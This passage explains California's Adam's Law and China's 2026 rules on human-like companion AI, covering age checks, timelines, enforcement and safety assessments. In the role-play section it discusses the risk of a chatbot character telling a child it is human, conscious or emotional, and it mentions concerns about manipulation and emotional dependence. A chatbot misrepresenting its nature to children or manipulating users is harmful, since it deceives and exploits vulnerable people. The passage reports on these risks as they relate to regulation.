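An operator that keeps children out only has to follow the rules on checking ages and explaining how it checks them. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect apps to rely mainly on an age signal from the phone's operating system. For websites, the state's proposed rules would not accept a user's own statement of their age.

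Adam's Law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its new duties begin on 1 July. It also deletes SB 243's rules for minors, so for six months neither the old break reminders nor the new time limits appear to apply.

One of the new duties is especially hard to meet in role-play, because it requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from telling a child that it is human, conscious or capable of emotion. The clause makes no exception for fiction, yet a character such as Beethoven implies all three whenever he talks about his anger at his father. A Beethoven trained on Character-LLM's protective scenes would be puzzled if a child asked whether he was a computer program. An on-screen notice could state that the character is artificial, but the character might still contradict it. Courts may have to decide whether a line spoken in character counts as the chatbot's own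 claim.

Public prosecutors can enforce Adam's Law. A child who suffers actual harm from a violation can also sue, or a parent can sue on the child's behalf.

### China's rules on human-like AI

China regulates these services under interim measures on human-like interactive AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other authorities adopted the measures on 10 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, and they took effect on 15 July. IAPP, a privacy organisation, links them to concerns about emotional dependence, manipulation and psychological harm, particularly among minors and older people. China's earlier rules on generative AI focused on content, algorithms and data.

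Duball's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* explains that China's measures limit how the models may behave and make providers liable for violations. A provider must assess the safety of its service and report to the provincial authorities before launch. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, it must do so again when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. California's law instead ties its risk assessments to new or substantially changed chatbots.

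The December 2025 draft covered AI that communicates and thinks in ways similar to humans and engages in "emotional interaction" with them. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed out that the regulatory burden would depend heavily on whether this meant only companions or nearly all chatbots. Companion apps such as MiniMax's Xingye are clearly covered on either reading, but it is less clear whether a general assistant that sometimes comforts its users is covered.
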